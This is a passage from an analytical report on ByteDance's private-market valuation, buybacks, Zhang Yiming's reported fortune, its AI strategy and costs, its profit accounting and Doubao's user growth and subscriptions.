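The first deal of 2026 had a much lower price. HSG, a venture capital firm formerly called Sequoia Capital China, owns just over 11% of ByteDance through several funds, some of which are close to the end of their terms. It wanted to move some of the shares into a new fund that it would also manage, valuing ByteDance at $350 billion to $370 billion, Wu reported in January. HSG planned to move only a small part of its stake, according to ION Analytics' *HSG to transfer part of ByteDance stake into continuation vehicle*.

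The new fund raised $3 billion and valued ByteDance at about $370 billion, according to Rallies' *Oracle Joins ByteDance US JV As $3B Continuation Vehicle Valuates Firm*, a short news summary. American investors used the deal to exit their investments, while Abu Dhabi's Lunate and Singaporean state funds were among those investing.

In February, the American investment firm General Atlantic was selling ByteDance shares at a valuation of $550 billion, according to Wang and Wu of Reuters. The firm first invested in 2017, when ByteDance was worth about $20 billion, and its chief executive sits on ByteDance's board. The size of the stake was not public.

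General Atlantic hoped to close the sale in March, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did. 钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, a contributor's commentary from November 2026, treats the sale as completed but does not name a buyer or give an amount. It is safer to treat $550 billion as an asking price. General Atlantic also valued its remaining shares at that level internally, which gave it a reason not to accept less.

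In April, a founding member of ByteDance was trying to sell about $900 million of shares. Digital Today, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the seller started at a valuation of $550 billion and raised it to more than $600 billion as investors showed interest. Several buyers were in talks, but the deal was not final.

The other high figures are even less certain. Augment's *ByteDance reportable trades near $600B without an IPO*, a newsletter item that cites Nikkei Asia, also gives roughly $600 billion for April, and mentions quotes of around $900 billion in the "gray market", where the shares are traded informally. A quote is only a proposed price, and when very few shares are available, one hopeful seller can quote a very high one.

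Data from Caplight, a firm that tracks secondary trades, valued ByteDance at about $330 billion in early 2026, Ramaswamy and Yang reported in *Why ByteDance's Stock Should Rise After TikTok Deal Closes*. In September, Caplight valued the company at about $630 billion, according to 信報財經新聞's *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%* (2026). ByteDance's value probably did not nearly double in well under a year. The $330 billion figure matches the 2025 buyback, and the $630 billion figure is close to what sellers were asking in the spring, so Caplight's estimate may simply have shifted from buyback prices to asking prices.

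### The 2026 buybacks

ByteDance started another staff buyback in October 2026 at $241.35 a share before tax. According to 凤凰网, that price had been circulating since early September, around the time of Hurun's snapshot. ByteDance told staff the buyback was meant to help those who needed cash.

Staff can't sell all their shares. They can sell half of each batch from an ordinary pay package once it vests (becomes theirs), and another 10% after each full year. They can sell all the vested shares from a performance award made before 2026, but at first only 55% of those from a newer award. Former employees can also sell shares.

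In November, ByteDance offered to buy up to $6 billion of shares from investors at the same price. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* first reported the offer, citing a letter to shareholders. The letter also described new shares for AI staff, with a value tied to that of the AI business. The offer values ByteDance at about $400 billion, 20% more than a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026).

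At that price, $6 billion buys about 25 million shares, or 1.5% of the company. If ByteDance cancelled them all and Zhang sold none of his, his stake would rise from 20.3% to 20.6%.

Anyone who could easily sell at a valuation of $550 billion or $600 billion would have little reason to accept $400 billion. If many investors accept the lower price, that would suggest the higher prices are available only for small amounts of stock.

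### Why ByteDance pays less than outside investors

ByteDance sets the price in its buybacks, so it can save money by setting a lower one, and employees who want cash have few alternatives. But the company has a reason not to go too low, because it pays employees partly in shares and a poor price would make those shares less attractive. In an auction, by contrast, the shares go to the bidder most optimistic about the company. Six of the seven bidders in November 2025 may have thought $480 billion was too much.

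Scarcity raises the price further. One of Cao and Fan's sources attributed the aggressive bidding to the rare chance to buy a substantial block of existing shares. Larger deals have been priced lower. HSG raised $3 billion at a valuation of about $370 billion, and ByteDance offered $6 billion at about $400 billion. The comparison is imperfect because HSG managed both the old funds and the new one, which also holds shares in other companies. But some of HSG's investors chose to sell at $370 billion in the same half-year that General Atlantic was asking for $550 billion. They probably couldn't all have sold at the higher price.

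The commentary in 钛媒体 argues that ByteDance deliberately keeps its price low so that shareholders don't expect too much while AI spending is reducing its profits. That is possible, but ByteDance hasn't said so, and its price has sometimes been higher than the price in outside trades. In September 2024, secondary trades reportedly valued the company at close to $230 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide. The $181 a share that ByteDance offered staff at about that time implies a valuation of about $300 billion. A simpler explanation is that ByteDance changes its price slowly, while outside investors react quickly to good and bad news.

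Older buybacks fit this explanation only partly. ByteDance first offered to buy back investors' shares in 2022, at $177 each, valuing the company at $300 billion. South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance approves US$3 billion share buy-back, its first for investors* reported that some small shareholders objected because the price was about a quarter below its peak a year earlier. In 2023, ByteDance cut its price to $160 for both staff and investors, according to *TikTok's drastic change* (Yao, 2023).

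The shareholders' complaint implies that the earlier peak was about $400 billion, the same as ByteDance's valuation in the 2026 buybacks. If the two valuations are comparable, ByteDance has only returned to its 2021 level, from before it launched Doubao.

### The deadline for a listing

The rights attached to a share also affect its price. According to Yao, ByteDance's articles of association let some preferred shareholders demand cash for their shares from November 2022 if the company had not listed. A share with that right is worth more than one without it, because its owner can demand cash even if nobody else wants to buy it.

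ByteDance faces a deadline to either go public or let outside shareholders sell back their entire stakes. The Business Times reports that the company proposed in the November letter to extend this deadline by four years, to 11 December 2030. The existing deadline must therefore fall in December 2026, weeks after the letter.

Cashing out investors without a listing could be very expensive. At the buyback valuation of $400 billion, buying HSG's 11% stake alone would cost $44 billion, roughly what ByteDance earns in a year. ByteDance may be using the $6 billion buyback partly to give investors some cash while asking them to wait for the rest.

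ByteDance is unlikely to list soon. Its board agreed in early May 2026 to postpone a listing, according to ChainCatcher's *ByteDance postpones IPO plans, with off-market gray market valuation approaching $1 trillion* (2026). Zhang reportedly thought that the valuation could still rise and that listing now would give too much of the benefit to late investors. Liang Rubo told staff that a listing was "not on the table at this time", according to Augment.

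It isn't clear whether Capital Today's shares came with a right to sell them back to ByteDance. If they did, part of the price, which valued ByteDance at $480 billion, was for a possible exit within about a year, and delaying that exit to 2030 would make similar shares less attractive. ByteDance doesn't seem to pay extra for such rights, since it offered staff and investors the same price in 2023 and again in 2026.

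### What Zhang is worth at each price

The table applies the 20.3% stake implied by Hurun's figures to each valuation. It uses Hurun's 2026 exchange rate of 6.72 yuan to the dollar throughout, so only the valuation changes.

| Price | ByteDance ($ billion) | Zhang's stake ($ billion) | Zhang's stake (CNY billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff buyback, autumn 2025 | 330 | 67 | 450 |
| HSG's new fund, 2026 | 370 | 75 | 505 |
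| Buybacks, October and November 2026 | 400 | 81 | 546 |
| Capital Today's purchase, November 2025 | 480 | 97 | 655 |
| General Atlantic's asking price, February 2026 | 550 | 112 | 750 |
| Caplight's estimate, September 2026 | 630 | 128 | 859 |

Zhang would be China's richest person at any of these prices. Even if ByteDance were valued at $400 billion, he would be CNY 136 billion ahead of Zhong Shanshan, who has CNY 410 billion. ByteDance's value would have to fall to about $300 billion for Zhong to catch up.

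Zhang's fortune is much less certain than his rank. The highest figure in the table is nearly twice the lowest, and Hurun's CNY 670 billion is close to what his stake would be worth at Capital Today's price. His fortune would reach a trillion yuan if ByteDance were worth about $730 billion.

### Did Hurun change the kind of price it used?

Hurun's implied valuation for 2025 was close to that autumn's staff buyback, but its 2026 valuation is about $90 billion above the buybacks and only about $10 billion above the valuation at which Capital Today bought shares. Hurun may therefore have used a buyback price in one year and a secondary price in the next. Its January 2026 estimate implies $389 billion, which matches neither price, so it is also possible that Hurun blended several prices or raised its valuation in steps.

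A change of this kind could account for much of Zhang's gain. ByteDance's buyback price rose 20% in dollars, or about 13% in yuan, from one autumn to the next. If Hurun had valued the company at $400 billion in 2026, Zhang's fortune would have grown by CNY 76 billion, or 16%, which is slightly more than 13% because Hurun's 2025 valuation was a little below the buyback's. The other CNY 124 billion of his reported CNY 200 billion gain depends on valuing the shares at a higher price than ByteDance was paying.

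The gap between the two kinds of price already existed in the autumn of 2025, when Capital Today paid 45% more than ByteDance was paying its staff, only about two months after the staff buyback began. Zhang's wealth rose 51% in dollars on the next rich list. Hurun could have arrived at most of that increase by replacing the staff buyback price with the price Capital Today paid.

Secondary prices alone give a result much closer to Hurun's. KrASIA's *General Atlantic sells ByteDance stake* mentions a private-market valuation of $400 billion in the second quarter of 2025. A rise from that to $600 billion would be 50% in dollars and about 41% in yuan, close to Hurun's 43%. Hurun may have got the percentage about right for the secondary market, though both of its valuations were below secondary prices.

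But this calculation starts from a figure that isn't tied to a named deal and ends with a sale that was not final. The buyback figures are much better documented, although they show only what ByteDance was willing to pay. A gain between 13% and a little over 40% seems reasonable, which puts Hurun's figure at the top of the range.

### The reasons that buyers and sellers gave

Capital Today didn't comment on its purchase, so the reported reasons come from other people. Cao and Fan say that, besides the scarcity of the shares, investors wanted a stake in ByteDance's fast-developing AI capabilities "as well as its global content and advertising businesses". This supports the idea that AI raised the price, but they don't say how much of the increase came from AI.

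Revenue growth is the more common explanation for the rise up to the end of 2025. BNN Bloomberg attributes the higher price in the autumn 2025 buyback to continued revenue growth, and Wu gives the same reason for the rise in ByteDance's valuation that year. The Standard links the March 2025 buyback price to a better outlook for Chinese technology shares.

SoftBank is the clearest case of an investor putting a value on AI. It took Doubao's potential into account when it raised its valuation of ByteDance in December 2024, nine months before the snapshot for the 2025 rich list. If other investors did the same, some of the value AI added to ByteDance came too early to count towards Zhang's 2026 gain, unless Hurun was late to include it.

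The sellers' reasons have little to do with AI. General Atlantic and HSG both had funds nearing the end of their terms and needed to return money to their investors. Wang and Wu note that General Atlantic's sale would be the first since the American government approved the TikTok deal in January. Ramaswamy and Yang thought the deal should raise the share price because it might clear the way for a listing.

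By the time sellers were asking for a $600 billion valuation, AI was regularly cited as one reason for it. Hu's *TikTok is ByteDance's global operation* attributes that valuation to Douyin's cash flow in China, TikTok's global reach and the growing AI business around Doubao.

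## What is ByteDance's AI strategy, and what does it cost?

ByteDance trains its own AI models, puts them into apps such as Doubao, and sells access to them through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The company started late, and Zhang reportedly thinks it will trail the best American developers until at least 2029. The effort is expensive, and in the first half of 2026 the group's profit fell even though its revenue grew by about 30%. If AI made ByteDance more valuable that year, it was because investors expected AI to make money later.

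### How ByteDance fell behind

In early 2024 Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, complained that employees were "not sensitive enough to external changes". His example was that staff had only started talking about ChatGPT in 2023, according to *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave* (Lim, 2024). OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and a delay of a few weeks would hardly have mattered, so Liang was presumably unhappy that ByteDance had paid so little attention to earlier language models. He also thought the company had become slow, and cited a task that staff expected to take 1,000 days of labour until a review cut it to 15.

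ByteDance launched Doubao in August 2023. That December, Lim notes, The Verge reported that the company was using OpenAI's technology to train its own chatbot, in violation of OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account.

ByteDance was giving AI a higher priority around the time of Liang's complaint. South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance* quotes a source close to the company who said Zhang and other influential people at ByteDance now saw AI as a battle the company had to win. Kelly Zhang, who had previously run Douyin, was managing the team behind the video-editing app CapCut, which was working confidentially on AI products. ByteDance was also reportedly developing models that turn text into images and video.

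By the end of 2024, ByteDance's AI researchers believed they had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zhang Chi, who joined the AI lab in early 2025, says in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, an interview with Chang Che, that this was only "by their own standard". Then DeepSeek's models showed that another Chinese developer was ahead. When Zhang Chi arrived, almost the whole department was trying to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to build a "thinking model", which works through a problem step by step before it answers.

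The recovery since then has been uneven. The Business Times credits the 2024 push with ByteDance's progress in AI, and names Doubao and the video-generation service Seedance as the successes. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI quoted by Fortune, thinks the company's strength is in images and video rather than text. In September 2026, ByteDance was still trying to catch up with its Chinese rivals Alibaba and Moonshot AI in language models, according to The Star's *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026).

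### How ByteDance divides the work

Seed, the research division led by Wu Yonghui, builds the models. In April 2025 ByteDance merged an older research group, AI Lab, into Seed along with its robotics team, so that the people building models would work more closely with those building robots. That history comes from KrASIA's *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026*, a translated article by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which had several sources inside or close to Seed.

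The app teams turn the models into products. Doubao is the largest, Dola is its overseas version, and Trae is a tool for programmers. Volcano Engine sells the models and computing power to other companies.

Until recently, the app teams did not have to use Seed's models. Trae launched in early 2025 with connections to DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code as well as an internal model. That was convenient for the product but bad for Seed. Teams avoided Seed's coding model because it was weak, and it improved slowly, partly because it had few real requests and corrections from programmers to learn from. In 2026 ByteDance began requiring several app departments to use Seed models, a Seed employee told 36Kr. The products may be slightly worse for a while as a result.

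This arrangement makes it hard to say what ByteDance's AI business earns or costs. The same model can answer questions in Doubao, write advertising copy for a merchant on Douyin, and serve a Volcano Engine customer. An accountant could charge the training cost to any of the three, and Seed would still look as if it only spent money. ByteDance doesn't publish a breakdown of these costs.

### The priorities for 2026

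KrASIA lists four priorities for ByteDance for the year: world models, coding, video generation, and making money from Doubao. ByteDance wants Doubao to generate some cash partly because the app's huge daily use has made inference, or running the trained model, a heavy expense.

World models simulate an environment that a user or robot can act in, such as a street that responds as someone walks down it, whereas video models only produce a clip. ByteDance also came to this late, because in 2024 it thought the technical route and commercial uses were unclear and that leading in video was more urgent. Wu then told Seed to release at least one world model by the end of 2026 and measure it against Google's Genie 3. In internal tests early in the year, ByteDance was about 10% behind the best systems, and Wu repeatedly told staff that the results were below expectations.

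ByteDance reorganised the work after the Lunar New Year. It set up a new group under Fan Haoqi, a former Meta researcher, to simulate three-dimensional worlds for games and entertainment, and merged two groups that had worked on robotics. The model that The Star described in September builds on Seedance and would let users create interactive worlds for live streams, short dramas and games. ByteDance could offer all of these on Douyin and TikTok, so a good world model could make those apps more valuable before it sells as a separate product.

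Coding receives the most investment after world models, according to one person close to Seed. ByteDance is also trying to keep its lead in video. A large stock of training data and more than 2,000 human reviewers helped make Seedance 2.0 good, but two people who work on the data said that adding more had stopped helping. They thought further progress would need cleaner data and more careful training afterwards.

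ByteDance budgets more for training data for world models than for any other type of model, yet KrASIA puts that budget at an eight-figure sum in yuan, or less than $15 million. That is trivial for a company of ByteDance's size, so most of its AI spending must go on computing and people.

### What Zhang does now

Zhang has not been chief executive since 2021, but the reports from 2026 describe him as setting the direction of Seed's research. In July he told the team that it would not rely on distillation to improve its models, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance's Seed Team Won't Rely on AI Distillation* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can bring a model close to a leading one at low cost, but it is a poor way to overtake it because the new model mostly learns to reproduce what the stronger one can already do.

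Zhang's reported view is that ByteDance should accept slower results instead of using other companies' outputs to climb the rankings for a while. His managers have since repeated it in public. Zhu Wenjia, who works on the later stages of training ByteDance's models, said at an awards ceremony in December that taking shortcuts this early could keep a developer from approaching the upper limit of intelligence, as reported by 王 (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*. Seed plans to concentrate on larger-scale pre-training, better data and more efficient training, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). (Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.)

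ByteDance's position against distillation is notable because OpenAI once suspended the company for training on OpenAI's technology. Avoiding distillation also costs more, because ByteDance has to buy or build what it could have obtained cheaply.

Zhang's best-known remarks come from a recent meeting of the whole AI team. The Business Times, citing Bloomberg News, reported a goal of competing with the leading American labs within three years. The Shanghai news site The Paper, which had its own sources, gave a more cautious account. It reported Zhang as saying that ByteDance was capable of competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that truly catching up would take until 2029 or 2030 "at the earliest" (范, 2026, *张一鸣谈字节AI*).

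The two reports probably describe the same message, since three years from late 2026 is late 2029, the earliest date in the Chinese version. But "at the earliest" makes the date sound like a warning, rather than the promise that a three-year goal suggests. Zhang may have intended both, since he was speaking to the people who would have to do the work.

He also told them that Seed's pre-training data was still smaller than that of the top foreign labs, and that this was the problem that most needed attention. According to foreign reports cited by 范, Seed is pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). That would put it in the same class as Anthropic's largest models. Bigger models generally need more data to make use of their size, so his concern about data is consistent with this plan.

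This means that in September 2026, ByteDance's founder did not expect the company to match the best AI developers for at least three years. Investors could still pay for its AI business, since an assistant for Chinese consumers can be worth a lot without beating Anthropic's best model. They would have been paying for ByteDance's position in China and in video, plus a chance of something larger around 2030.

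### Hiring and the AI tracking shares

ByteDance is hiring more selectively and offering more to the people it wants. One recruiter told 36Kr that the company had stopped hiring broadly from outside at high salaries, and that it would promote younger people and pay more for algorithm jobs. The Business Times reports that ByteDance is building up an AI team in the United States and already gives its AI staff better share arrangements than other employees.

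The November 2026 letter to shareholders set out a plan to give employees of the AI division a total of 300 million shares that track the value of the AI business. A tracking share rises and falls with the value of one part of a company, although the whole company still owns that part.

Suppose ByteDance is worth $400 billion, including $100 billion for its AI business. If the AI business doubles in value and nothing else changes, an ordinary share rises by 25% and a tracking share by 100%. If Douyin's advertising doubles instead, only the ordinary share gains. A researcher who expects AI to succeed would much rather have the tracking share.

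The plan suggests that management expects the AI business to grow faster than ByteDance as a whole, or at least that the people it wants to keep do. It also suggests that AI is still a fairly small part of the company's value. If AI already made up most of that value, the two kinds of share would rise and fall almost together, and there would be little reason to create a new one.

A less flattering explanation is that ordinary ByteDance shares are not attractive enough. The valuation at which ByteDance offers to buy back shares from investors rose by only 20% in a year, while the founders of AI companies such as Zhipu were joining the rich list. Tracking shares let ByteDance offer something more like a stake in a start-up without spinning one off. Both explanations can be true, and neither means that the AI business has already become more valuable.

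The 300 million tracking shares could represent 5% or 50% of ByteDance's AI business, depending on how many units the company divides it into. The company's total of about 1.65 billion ordinary shares doesn't determine that percentage. To run the scheme, ByteDance will have to value its AI business and update that valuation. The valuations for September 2025 and September 2026 would be the most useful figures for checking Hoogewerf's claim, but ByteDance has not published any.

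The scheme also reduces Zhang's share of the AI business's growth, because any growth that goes to staff through tracking shares doesn't go to ordinary shareholders like him. The letter came two months after Hurun's snapshot date, so this could only affect later rankings.

### Chips, data centres and the $30 billion loan

Large models need specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia makes the most sought-after ones. The Business Times has reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed combined orders of more than $35 billion. One source said Nvidia had told its partners that they might receive only 5 to 10% of what they had requested, because demand was so high. A company can therefore end up spending far less than the value of its orders.

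ByteDance is also developing its own inference chips, according to IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026). Training a model takes enormous computing power for a limited time, but inference costs recur with every question, so with Doubao's traffic even a small saving per answer adds up. Inference chips are also generally easier to design than training chips.

Yicai Global reported in December 2026 that ByteDance had completed the pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. ByteDance can therefore train a model without Nvidia, but doing the same for a model with 10 trillion parameters would be much harder, and there is no sign yet that it has tried.

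Chinese companies have also got around the shortage by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which avoids importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's November article *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. ByteDance, which has its headquarters in Beijing, is an obvious target. The rule came too late to affect the 2026 rich list, unless investors had already allowed for it. Depending on how many licences Washington grants, it could make Zhang's date of 2029 or 2030 harder to meet.

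ByteDance recently borrowed about $30 billion from banks, probably to pay for all this. 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) calls it the largest loan in the company's history and says the money may go towards AI. A company can use a general loan for anything, including buying back shares, but this one equals about nine months of profit at the rate of early 2026, and it is hard to think of another project at ByteDance that would need so much.

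Other Chinese companies were selling shares to fund AI at the same time. Alibaba sought about $10 billion from new shares, and Zhipu sought $5 billion from shares and convertible bonds. ByteDance borrowed instead, which avoided reducing Zhang's percentage of the company but left him with more of the risk. If ByteDance spent the whole $30 billion and got nothing of value from it, a 20.3% stake would be worth about $6 billion less.

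### What happened to profit

ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion on revenue of $120 billion in the first half of 2026. Profit fell by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier. The figures come from three people with knowledge of the results who spoke to The Information for *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. ByteDance didn't comment.

Net margin, the share of revenue left as profit after all costs, shows the squeeze more clearly. It was 26% in 2023, according to 凤凰网科技, and the table gives the later figures. The 2025 margin is that year's reported profit divided by revenue.

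| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Net profit ($ billion) | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 155 | 33 | 21% |
| 2025 | 200 | 42 | 21% |
| First half of 2026 | 120 | 20 | 16.7% |

On these figures, the margin fell sharply in 2024, held steady over 2025 as a whole, and fell again in 2026. If profit in the first half of 2026 was down 1% to 9% from a year earlier, then profit in the first half of 2025 was $20 billion to $22 billion on revenue of about $92 billion, a margin of 22% to 24%. That puts the margin for the second half of 2025 at only 19% to 20%, so the latest decline had begun before 2026.

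If ByteDance had kept its profit margin from early 2025, it would have earned $26 billion to $29 billion in the first half of 2026. It earned $6 billion to $9 billion less. That shortfall is a rough estimate of how much its costs outgrew its revenue. AI is probably the largest part, since The Information's sources blamed AI investment, but it can't be the only part, because a Douyin executive also mentioned slower growth in domestic online shopping when explaining the weaker margin of late 2025.

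ByteDance's cash spending on AI could be much larger than the resulting fall in its profit. A company deducts the price of chips from its profit gradually, over the years it expects to use them, while it deducts salaries, electricity and rented computing immediately. If ByteDance bought $10 billion of chips and wrote them off over five years, its profit would fall by $2 billion a year. On that schedule, chips bought in 2026 would reduce profit until about 2030, whether or not the models trained on them succeed.

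### Did profit rise by 27% in 2025 or fall by 70%?

The $42 billion for 2025 was up 27% from the year before, 信報財經新聞 reported in September 2026. Yet several outlets had reported in April that ByteDance's 2025 profit fell by more than 70%. Yang's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed heavy spending on AI chips, model development and computing in the second half of the year.

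Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin, accepted the figure in a post but disputed the explanation. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026), he said the fall came mainly from changes in the value of preferred stock and the cost of options, and that both revenue and profit grew excluding those items. He added that the operating margin had dipped slightly in the second half. The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending* reports that he said the 70% fall was calculated under International Financial Reporting Standards, the accounting rules used in much of the world outside the United States.

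Li didn't explain how preferred stock can wipe out so much profit, but the usual cause is an accounting requirement. Under the international rules, a company generally has to treat shares it may be forced to buy back, such as ByteDance's preferred shares, as debt, and it often records that debt at the shares' current value. When the company becomes more valuable, the debt grows, and the company reports the increase as a loss even though no money leaves its bank account.

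The amounts could be large enough to explain the gap between the two profit figures. If the 2024 profit under these rules was also about $33 billion, a fall of more than 70% would leave less than $10 billion, at least $32 billion short of the other figure. If such preferred shares made up a third of ByteDance and the valuation in its accounts rose by $100 billion, the resulting loss would be $33 billion. Share options also reduce reported profit, because the recorded cost of paying staff in shares rises with the shares' value.

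AI spending alone could hardly have cut profit by $23 billion. Revenue grew by about $45 billion in 2025, so costs would have had to rise by about $68 billion in one year. That is more than twice the record loan, and only part of the spending on chips would have counted as a cost that year. ByteDance would also have had to lose more than $10 billion in the second half, after earning at least $20 billion in the first. A fall that large would be far more than a slight dip in the operating margin.

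Accounting items therefore probably explain nearly all of the gap, and the 27% rise is the better measure of how the business performed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ByteDance doesn't publish full accounts and Li has an interest in making the year look good. But the later figures from The Information's sources fit his version well.

If the explanation is right, ByteDance's rising valuation partly caused the 70% fall. The increase made Zhang richer but would also have produced a paper loss in the company's accounts, which several headlines presented as a cost of AI.

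A third figure for 2025 fits neither account. In December, Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) reported net income of about $40 billion for the first nine months. If the full-year profit was $42 billion, ByteDance made only about $2 billion in the last quarter, after at least $18 billion in the third. Such a sharp fall is unlikely, so Bloomberg's sources were probably using another measure of profit. The choice of measure affects how expensive ByteDance looks, since Hurun's valuation is nearly twelve times a profit of $42 billion but ten times a profit of $50 billion.

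## How many people use Doubao, and does it earn money?

Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, more than twice as many as its nearest Chinese rival. It almost certainly costs ByteDance far more than it earns, although the company publishes no accounts for it. Doubao began charging consumers on 24 June 2026, one day before Hurun published the CNY 3.3 trillion valuation behind Zhang's fortune, so subscription income came too late to affect that valuation.

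### From 157 million monthly users to 419 million

An app's monthly active users are the people who open it at least once in a month, and its daily active users are those who open it on a given day. The daily count is a better measure of habitual use, because someone who asks one question in a month adds as much to the monthly count as someone who uses the app every evening.

The research firm QuestMobile counted 157 million monthly users for Doubao in August 2025, Xu reported alongside that year's rich list. The table shows QuestMobile's later counts, in millions, for Doubao, Alibaba's Qianwen (also written Qwen) and DeepSeek. The counts come from 每日新闻摘录's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026), 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) and 杨's *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026).

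| Month | Doubao | Qianwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 345 | 166 | 127 |
| June 2026 | 382 | 167 | 130 |
| September 2026 | 419 | 158 | 123 |

Doubao gained about 27 million users a month up to March and about 12 million a month after that. Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, was outside QuestMobile's top three in June, so it had fewer users than DeepSeek.

The gap in daily use is wider. On 30 September, 181 million people opened Doubao and 29 million opened Qianwen, according to 杨. These daily users made up 43% of Doubao's monthly users and 18% of Qianwen's.

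Other firms' counts differ because they measure different things. The data firm Xsignal put Doubao's monthly users at 528 million in June, but *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) explains that this count includes the website as well as the app. Comparing that figure with QuestMobile's 157 million would exaggerate the growth.

Average use per person also fell slightly as Doubao gained users. In September, the average user opened it 72.0 times and spent 132.5 minutes in it, down 6.1% and 7.8% from June, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). Monthly users rose by 10% over the same period, so total time in Doubao rose by only about 1%. QuestMobile describes the lower use across AI apps as a natural sorting of users rather than a loss. That may be right, but DeepSeek's remaining users were opening it more often and staying longer.

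ByteDance's Hongguo app, which shows free short dramas, grew faster than Doubao and overtook it in September with 430 million users, according to 财新网's *QuestMobile报告：红果短剧用户量达4.3亿 超越豆包* (2026). In June, Hongguo had 14 million fewer users than Doubao.

### How ByteDance brought people in

Doubao grew slowly at first. In the spring of 2024, eight months after its launch, it had a little over 4 million monthly users on Apple devices in China, more than Baidu's Ernie Bot had, according to Fortune (2024).

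Douyin gave ByteDance a cheap way to reach many more users. Sacra's *Doubao Integrated Into Douyin Ecosystem* describes how the company put the assistant into Douyin's direct messages and video sidebars, so people could try it without first looking for a chatbot. Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, and ByteDance had spent less on marketing it than on any of its other apps of that size, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance’s Doubao App Surpasses 100 Million Daily Active Users* (2025). Tencent spent more to promote Yuanbao, with advertising spending reaching nearly CNY 6 billion by July 2025, according to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*.

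That comparison makes Doubao look somewhat better than it should. ByteDance could have sold the space it gave Doubao inside Douyin to advertisers, and a marketing budget may not include that lost income.

Price mattered too, since search, writing, image generation, and voice and video conversations are all free. When it announced the paid version, ByteDance promised to keep them free. People who don't like typing can talk to the app, which probably appeals to older users, who along with students make up much of its audience.

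ByteDance is also trying to get Doubao onto phones as a built-in assistant. *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026) links to Yicai reports that a second-generation Doubao phone went on sale in September 2026, and that Doubao soon advised owners of one model, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, against repeatedly trying to log in to Tencent's game Honor of Kings. Tencent is a rival of ByteDance, and a phone assistant is much less useful if it doesn't work with rivals' apps.

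### The holiday promotions of early 2026

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent spent billions of yuan over the Lunar New Year holiday in February to win users for their AI assistants. Doubao had more than 100 million daily users during the holiday, according to Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026). It also provided interactive features for the state broadcaster's New Year gala, and ByteDance counted 1.9 billion interactions on New Year's Eve, as MoonFox reports. Alibaba's Qianwen used shopping to attract users and took nearly 200 million orders.

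The promotions inflated Qianwen's figures for a month. Xsignal counted 72 million monthly Qianwen users in January and 322 million in February. The number then fell to between 170 million and 190 million before passing 200 million again in June. Yuanbao had 114 million monthly users around the holiday, by Tencent's own count, then dropped below 100 million.

Doubao kept its new users. 杜 and 罗 report that its monthly user total was nearly 60% higher in June than in January and had stayed at around 500 million since March. Most of the half-year's growth therefore came around the holiday. The promotions may have sped up growth that Doubao would have had anyway, since it was already growing quickly in 2025.

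### Subscriptions

The paid version, Doubao Professional, costs CNY 68, CNY 200 or CNY 500 a month (about $10, $30 or $74), depending on how much the subscriber wants to use it. A year costs CNY 688, CNY 2,048 or CNY 5,088. Subscribers get a stronger model and at least five times the free allowance for office tasks, in which Doubao can operate the user's computer, fill in spreadsheets or build a website. ByteDance also announced a student price of CNY 38 a month, according to 龙 in *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*.

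The cheapest plan is about half the price of ChatGPT Plus, but when it launched in China, Qianwen and Yuanbao were free for basic use and Moonshot AI's Kimi started at CNY 49. 黄 (2026), in *字节开始跟你算账了*, puts the average that Chinese users are willing to pay for AI at CNY 48.3 a month. 黄 also argues that ByteDance has priced the product for the wrong audience, because students and older people have little use for office automation and many professionals think other assistants do it better.

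ByteDance had not disclosed the number of subscribers or the revenue from them by late July, and no figure seems to have come out since. The best substitute is an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley, reported by 龙. The bank assumed that Doubao would have 345 million to 525 million monthly users, that 0.3% to 3.0% of them would pay, and that each subscriber would bring in about $98 a year. This gives annual revenue of $101 million to $1.5 billion, with a middle range of $426 million to $684 million.

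The range depends on these assumptions and is too wide to be a forecast, but even $1.5 billion would be less than 1% of ByteDance's 2025 revenue. The company isn't treating the share of users who pay as a main target for 2026, and first wants to find out whether the paid features are useful.

### Advertising and shopping

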